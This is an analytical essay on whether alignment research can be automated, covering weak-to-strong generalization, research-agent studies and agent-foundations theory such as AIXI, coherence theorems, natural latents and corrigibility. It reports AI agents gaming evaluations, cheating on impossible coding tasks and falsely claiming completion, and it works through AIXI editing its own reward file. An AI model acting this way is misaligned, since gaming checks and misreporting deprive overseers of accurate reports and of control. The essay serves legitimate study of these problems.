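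A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that research on making AI more capable can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from its failures. If alignment research has neither advantage, it may be harder to automate no matter how much effort people put into it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan like Carlsmith's in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The key output is a single probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing another goal. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves until experiments showed they were wrong, but an error in this assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

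The evidence behind that probability may also be weaker than it looks, because papers that share an assumption can all be wrong if the assumption is false. In the same way, a single cause can explain why a model passes many tests.

Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents also sometimes cheat or misreport their work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples.

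### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study part of this problem. They used a weak model in place of people and a strong model in place of a superhuman system. The weak model labelled examples, with some mistakes, and they trained the strong model on those labels. They wanted to know whether the strong model would reproduce those mistakes or do better than the weak model.

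They measured the result by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong student trained on the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 81%, and C is 90%, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. Burns and colleagues found that strong students usually did better than their teachers. When they adjusted the training to reinforce the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

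Calculating C requires the correct answers. Researchers have these when they test old models on known tasks, but not when people are the teachers and nobody knows the answers. Results from experiments with weak models as teachers could also be too optimistic. A strong model has been trained on a great deal of text about people, including how they go wrong, so it may predict human mistakes more easily than a weak model's. It could then become the "human simulator" that ARC worried about.

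This was the problem that Anthropic gave to the research agents that reached a PGR of 0.97. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how well the agents' ideas worked in other settings. The agents had developed the ideas on a task about predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Anthropic tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set the method up badly, but they also say that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

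Some agents found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, such as training many copies of a model and keeping the one that happened to score highest, or working out correct answers from small changes in their score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. That leaves human researchers with the problem of outer alignment, because they have to write the objective that the agents will pursue.

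### What research agents can already do

The August study gave the agents several objectives at once. Chen and colleagues chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train them out of small models. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and a method counted only if the model kept its general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues used only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

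For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

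Another experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours optimising for that audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence of alignment than the other agents' results on benchmarks they never saw. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive further reinforcement learning.

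The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents cannot work on faults that have no benchmark.

AI now does a good deal of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so any blind spots they have about their own work would distort it.

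*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI decides which experiment to run next. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

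Soares expected deciding what to do next to be the part of research that required dangerous habits of thought. The August study shows that a model can now make these decisions well when benchmarks supply a score. The study can't show whether the model acquired those habits, because a model could choose good experiments with or without them.

Gillen once said he might change his mind about AI-run alignment research if models stayed at the level of a human researcher for two years, which would give people time to learn how to get good work out of them. But Anthropic's research agents moved from Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 to Claude Opus 4.8 in August.

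### Proofs and proposals

A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would in one respect be easier to trust than a modest paper on alignment, even though the problem has been open for more than 160 years. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, whether the author was honest, confused or trying to please. A false theorem could pass only if the checker had a fault, so a pass is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. Developers can also train a model on the checker's results without teaching it to be persuasive.

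There is no comparable check for the research agent's proposals. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". In 2024, Gillen and Barnett similarly thought that training could get useful answers from an AI where a final answer can be checked, as with a theorem or a well-specified algorithm, but not where the work consists of many small judgements, as in choosing a research direction.

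If Gillen and Barnett are right, the laboratory should expect its agent to become superhuman at the computer-checkable parts of alignment research long before anyone can tell how good it is at the rest. Skill at checkable tasks might carry over to the others. Models already write well, for example, even though a computer can't verify the quality of an essay. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* attributes their writing to training on similar tasks, where people can give reliable feedback. People judge alignment research much less reliably.

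The laboratory could try to make more of the work checkable by computer. An agent might state its alignment method as a theorem and supply a formal proof. In prover-estimator debate, for example, a proof checker could have caught the error that the method's inventors corrected in July 2026, but it could not have determined whether the arguments people care about are stable, or whether training finds an estimator like the one in the proof. Even in pure mathematics, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. That is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agreed on the statement long ago, but nobody has a formal statement of "this system will do what we want" for a proof checker to use.

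## What the theory of agency has established so far

Anyone trying to prove that an AI system will do what people want would first have to define what it means for a system to pursue something. The theory of agency offers several such definitions and some theorems about them. These definitions and theorems differ in how much the laboratory could conclude from them about the objective it gives its research agent.

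### Coherence theorems

Coherence theorems start from self-defeating choices. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up an hour of computing time for each swap to a plan it prefers. Someone could lead it from A to C, C to B, and B back to A. It would end up with the plan it started with and three fewer hours of computing time.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It places four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in circles, and a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a preference. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. An agent that meets all four conditions has a utility function u such that it prefers A to B exactly when

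E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

Training tends to remove wasteful choices, so the theorem gives some reason to expect very capable agents to look as if they maximise a utility function u. But the theorem allows any u. An agent that wants the panel's approval and an agent that wants sound methods can both meet the four conditions, so coherent behaviour is not evidence for one over the other.

Even a system that nobody can exploit does not always maximise a utility function. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth describes looking for the utility function of a financial market. Nobody can reliably drain money from an ideal market, yet economists have proved that such a market need not have a utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on its history.

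For example, suppose a market's traders hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares between them. Half the traders always keep 80% of their wealth in Apple and 20% in Google, and the other half do the reverse. If the two groups are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left the first group with seven ninths of the wealth, two thirds of all the wealth is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function of those holdings can explain both prices.

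An AI system made of many agents, or of several competing drives, might be like this market, so developers who saw that it wasted nothing could not conclude that it had a single objective to check.

### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that has a complete rule for learning and choosing. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives and discards those that disagree with its experience so far. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

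Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward from π if program q is the world)

where the sum runs over the remaining programs and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and some of them never finish.

Since the definition is complete, we can work out what AIXI would do in the research agent's place. Suppose it receives a daily score between 0 and 1, and honest work earns 0.7. Two programs fit everything it has seen. In one, the score always comes from the panel. In the other, which is three bits longer, the score is whatever number is in a file that AIXI could edit. The longer program has an eighth of the weight, or a probability of one in nine. If AIXI tries editing the file and fails, it loses one day's 0.7. If it succeeds with 1,000 days left, it gains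 0.3 a day, or 300 in total. The expected gain from trying is

(1/9) × 300 − (8/9) × 0.7 ≈ 32.7

so AIXI tries. If nobody punished failed attempts, it would try at any probability of success above about 0.23%.

AIXI is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a theory of agency would be enough for outer alignment, because the laboratory could understand it perfectly and still have given it the wrong objective. A designer could replace the reward with a function that scores the state of the world, but would then have to write that function. But the theory does expose the fault before anyone builds the agent, which months of good scores would not do.

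AIXI is also not part of the world it acts on. It considers only computable worlds, and since AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of them contains it. Every real AI system is instead in the position of Emmy, a robot described in *Embedded Agency* (2019) who is part of her environment. Emmy is too small to store one complete and correct hypothesis about the world, so she can't reason by starting with all the hypotheses and ruling out the false ones. She can also modify herself, so she needs a way to be sure that she won't change her goals for the worse.

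### Tests for agents and their world models

People often attribute goals to things without a clear test for whether they have any. Wentworth points out in the interview that biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it were making decisions. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and otherwise stops and tumbles into a random new direction. But the biologists' models are chemical equations, and nobody knows how to derive a goal from them.

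In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a causal test that defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides to the opposite side a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides to the opposite side three quarters of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time and going left succeeds 70%. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice will switch to the left, while a clockwork mouse built to turn right will keep turning right.

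The same approach can identify an agent's goals. Experimenters cut a variable's effects on everything else, then change how the variable comes about. If the agent still responds, the variable is one of its goals and not just a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues did something close to this when they changed what o3's checkpoints believed the grader wanted. The laboratory could similarly test whether its agent responds to approval that has no further effects.

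This test is more useful than a coherence theorem because it can distinguish agents with different goals, but it covers only the variables that experimenters think to include and can safely change. The result can also depend on how long the system has to adapt. A bacterium in a pool where sugar marked poison would probably keep swimming towards the sugar, although its descendants might evolve to avoid it. And if the test showed that an agent wanted approval, the laboratory would still have to decide whether it should want approval.

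In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that others can recover this model from its choices. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30% of the time, and an ideal agent must choose between two goals for 100 pushes: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. The agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as k increases, it switches from "more than" to "at most" when k is about 30. Dividing that k by 100 gives the probability to within about 0.01. Agents that sometimes fail give rougher estimates, which improve as the goals get longer. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of an environment whose rules don't change.

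The theorem counts against the hope that a system could pursue many different long-term goals by habit alone, without representing what its actions would lead to. It is not evidence about which goal the system has, since the agent in the proof uses the same model for every goal it is given. The model could still help people judge the agent's plans by showing what the agent expects to happen. But the method recovers predictions only about states that people have already defined and the agent can observe. People would need to know that the agent's model contains the same concepts as their own before they could use the model to learn about things nobody observes directly.

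### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Two minds can make identical predictions while using different latent variables, so agreement about what will happen does not by itself mean that they share concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which shared concepts are guaranteed.

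Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and Λ a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common:

P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in either portion gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, knowing the positions of the molecules in one portion doesn't help us predict those in the other.

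For a smaller example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be red or blue, and two cameras photograph it. Each photograph shows the ball's colour and a speck of dust, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, independent of everything else. A person explains the photographs using the ball's colour. Once we know the colour, each of the four possible pairs of speck positions has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so mediation holds. Either photograph reveals the colour, so redundancy holds too.

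An AI system predicts the same photographs, but nobody knows which latent variable it uses. Call that variable B, and assume only that it also accounts for everything the photographs have in common. Suppose that for some value of B the ball could still be either colour, red with probability p and blue with probability 1 − p. Given B, the two photographs are independent, so the chance that the first shows red and the second shows blue is

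p × (1 − p)

But the photographs never disagree about the colour, so this must be zero, and p must be 0 or 1. Every value of B therefore fixes the colour. However strange the AI's concept is, anyone with the right dictionary could translate its value into the colour.

| What B records | Accounts for what the photographs share | Fixes the colour |
|---|---|---|
| The first speck | No | No |
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
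| The whole first photograph | Yes | Yes |

The table also shows why redundancy is necessary. If the person's concept included the second speck, an AI that recorded only the first photograph would have no equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these assumptions, natural latents are the only concepts with guaranteed translations.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. If each photograph independently shows the wrong colour 1% of the time, seeing one photograph leaves about 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the ball's colour. By the theorem, learning B then leaves at most twice that, or about 0.16 bits. In the worst case, the best guess from B would still be right about 92% of the time.

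Shared concepts could help designers write an objective. Suppose the laboratory wants a robot to keep the ball red. If the laboratory rewards red photographs, the robot can put red filters over the lenses. Instead, the laboratory could use labelled photographs to find which values of the robot's internal variable B mean "red", then tell the robot to choose plans that result in one of those values. The laboratory would not need to define colour in terms of molecules and light. If the robot's model distinguished a red ball from a red filter, covering the lenses would no longer count as success.

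But the photographs might not be enough to pick out that concept. Without filters, "the ball is red" and "both photographs look red" are true in exactly the same cases. Both meet the conditions, so they count as the same concept under the theorem, and the laboratory might point the robot at the wrong one. This is the same problem as ARC's translator and simulator.

The approximate guarantee is also an average over ordinary cases. In an example from the paper, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Either batch usually reveals which side is favoured, and the theorem shows that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are almost fair. An agent under strong optimisation pressure might seek out cases like the nearly fair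 coins, where its concept and the person's disagree.

Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem applies only when the two minds make the same predictions about the observations. A person and a system above the capability threshold could agree about photographs of a ball, but they would probably predict different effects from a new alignment method.

### Whether corrigibility has an exact definition

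Corrigibility might be easier to define than everything people value. But an AI that accepts correction could still talk its overseers out of correcting it, so a definition would have to distinguish giving advice from manipulating people. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) looks for that distinction and doesn't find one. He guesses that neither corrigibility nor any related concept has a True Name that would be useful for alignment.

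He thinks people find these concepts simple because they imagine free will as a cause that has no earlier cause. If Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, we trace the event back to Bob's will and say he manipulated Ahmed. But everything a person wants has earlier causes, and an AI that understood people well would see those causes everywhere. People also choose their words based on whether they approve, which is why a book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

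Byrnes considers several replacements. One is to penalise any difference between what people want after talking to the AI and what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. This would discourage the AI from telling people true facts, because facts can change what they want. Byrnes later said he may have overstated this problem. Another is to require the AI not to care what people end up believing. It would then be poor at explaining alignment research, since a good teacher cares whether the student understands. A third identifies an agent as something whose goals are easier to predict than its actions. Someone brainwashed into making paperclips would still pass this test by making them cleverly.

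Wentworth replied that capable minds may have to solve a similar problem internally. They divide problems into subproblems, and the process working on one subproblem must not take over resources meant for the others. He argued that some form of corrigibility might therefore emerge in any general intelligence, although he admitted that his argument does not show what it would look like. Byrnes answered that a person drying a sweater before going out keeps the larger goal in mind, so no separate module needs to be corrigible. Wentworth pointed out that people often lose sight of the larger goal.

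Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of one mind usually serve the same overall goal, so whatever keeps them from interfering with one another might not protect a person whose goals the AI doesn't share. Byrnes's conclusion is also limited, because he is working on AI that resembles the human brain and declines to comment on whether an AI based on language models could simply learn people's judgements about which influences are acceptable.

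### Whether there is a better theory to find

Researchers in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency". Cole Wyeth, who works in the field, gives a probability of about 65% that this is simply wrong. In *We are confused about agency*, he argues that economics, decision theory, learning theory and other fields already share powerful concepts for describing agents. He compares agency to life, where evolution, DNA and thermodynamics explain a great deal about organisms in general, but biologists also have to study many separate mechanisms. Wyeth expects agency to be similarly many-sided, and thinks researchers should work on the particular confusions that matter for safety. For instance, nobody knows what it would mean for people to be able to read all the knowledge in a powerful learning system, or for one system to reliably let another correct it.

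Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that the phrase does not mean researchers lack a theory. He says they have one, expected utility maximisation, but its anomalies suggest that a much better one remains to be found. Before Einstein found a better theory, physicists could also have said that their equations for space and time worked well. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that the principles of agency are scale-free, so evidence from economics and politics can improve work on alignment.

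Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for agents with limited computing power. One participant pointed out that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth agreed, but said this only describes what a clean theory would look like and doesn't show that one exists. The market without a utility function is an anomaly of the kind Ngo has in mind. It doesn't settle the disagreement between Ngo and Wyeth, because researchers might explain it by letting preferences depend on history, without changing the rest of the theory.

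Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, thinks that core concepts are missing. He notes that it is hard to imagine an insight before anyone has had it, so a biologist after Linnaeus could have said that classifying species had ended the confusion about life. Even a biologist in 1900 knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. Benson-Tilsen takes the core of a mind to be whatever determines its ultimate effects and survives when the mind modifies itself. Wyeth doubts that there is a general answer to what determines a mind's effects, just as there is none for an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen replies that ecosystems are a poor comparison because minds, unlike ecosystems, steer themselves back on course after a disturbance.

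Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen agree that existing concepts are not enough to align an AI. Wyeth would say that "we are confused about AI alignment", which he considers a narrower and more useful claim. In practice, they disagree about whether anyone can understand trust or correction without first understanding minds in general. Benson-Tilsen doubts it because a system able to rewrite itself might remove whatever its designers had understood. That is a serious worry for systems above the capability threshold, but addressing it requires a theory of which properties survive self-rewriting, which may be much less than a theory of everything minds do.

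### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes his work as somewhere between mathematics and science. He is studying something real, but he does it by trying to state and prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, building one to test would be far too dangerous, and he thinks existing models don't show the behaviour in question. He believes people already have the information they need about agents and lack only the understanding. He also points out that nuclear physicists got the first reactions mostly right on the first try.

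One commenter objected that we can study both people and current AI models, and saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either of them. The commenter added that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that we remember the exceptions because they are striking. Another replied that most experiments are also forgotten, and that thought experiments produced some of the most important ideas in science, including Einstein's account of simultaneity.

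The critic has the better argument about whether experiments matter, because a proof can show what follows from a definition of agency but not that a particular trained network fits the definition. Wentworth agrees with Altair that researchers should study ideal agents, but unlike Altair, he looks to real agents for hints about what the ideal is. He treated the market as evidence that the coherence theorems needed revision.

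In June 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that agent foundations cannot need "more empirical grounding". The writer reasoned that if agency is a well-defined subject like computability, its theory will end up as a self-contained body of concepts and proofs, and experiments will add nothing to it, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of computability. If agency is not well defined, the experiments belong to whatever subjects replace it. A commenter replied that to be useful for solving alignment, the theory still needs to describe present examples of the problem. The writer agreed that this would be best, but thought researchers might also understand some simpler and more powerful kind of agent well enough to protect people from other kinds.

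The dilemma is too simple, because experiments can help people choose a definition even if the experiments don't appear in the finished theory. But it does separate the question of whether a theory of agency is correct from the question of whether it applies to the laboratory's agent, and the two are easy to confuse.

A companion essay, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, suggests a way to test the whole programme. Kant tried to list every possible concept of God and show that none contained enough to prove that God exists. Someone could similarly list the levels of abstraction at which people might define agency and ask whether each definition contains enough to prove anything useful. The coherence theorems would fail this test if the aim were to learn an agent's objective, because their definition of an agent fits every objective equally well. Nobody has completed such a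 list, so this one failure doesn't refute the programme.

### Designing a system and verifying one

Benson-Tilsen suggested that to design one safe mind, people need to understand minds somewhat more generally. Wyeth disagreed, arguing that designing something that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing works. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions can be sure that their own program will stop, without being able to tell whether other people's programs will.

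If Wyeth is right, developers could justifiably expect outer alignment without a general theory of agency. They would still need a theory of the specific system they were building, covering the properties their argument depended on. Quantilizers are a small-scale example, since the limit on the harm they do follows from how they choose actions, whatever their objective.

However, developers don't design today's most capable models in this sense. They choose the data, the rewards and the size of the network, and training finds the weights. Working out what the resulting agent is pursuing is therefore more like checking an arbitrary program than writing a simple one. A more principled design might not remove the difficulty, because, as Wyeth points out, even agents built on a clear theory tend to become opaque as they run. For example, practical approximations of AIXI start from a one-line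 definition and end up with learned models that people can't read.

The designed properties also have to last. A quantilizer's guarantee holds only while the system keeps sampling as designed. If the system could rewrite its own code, its designers would need a reason to expect it not to change the sampling step.
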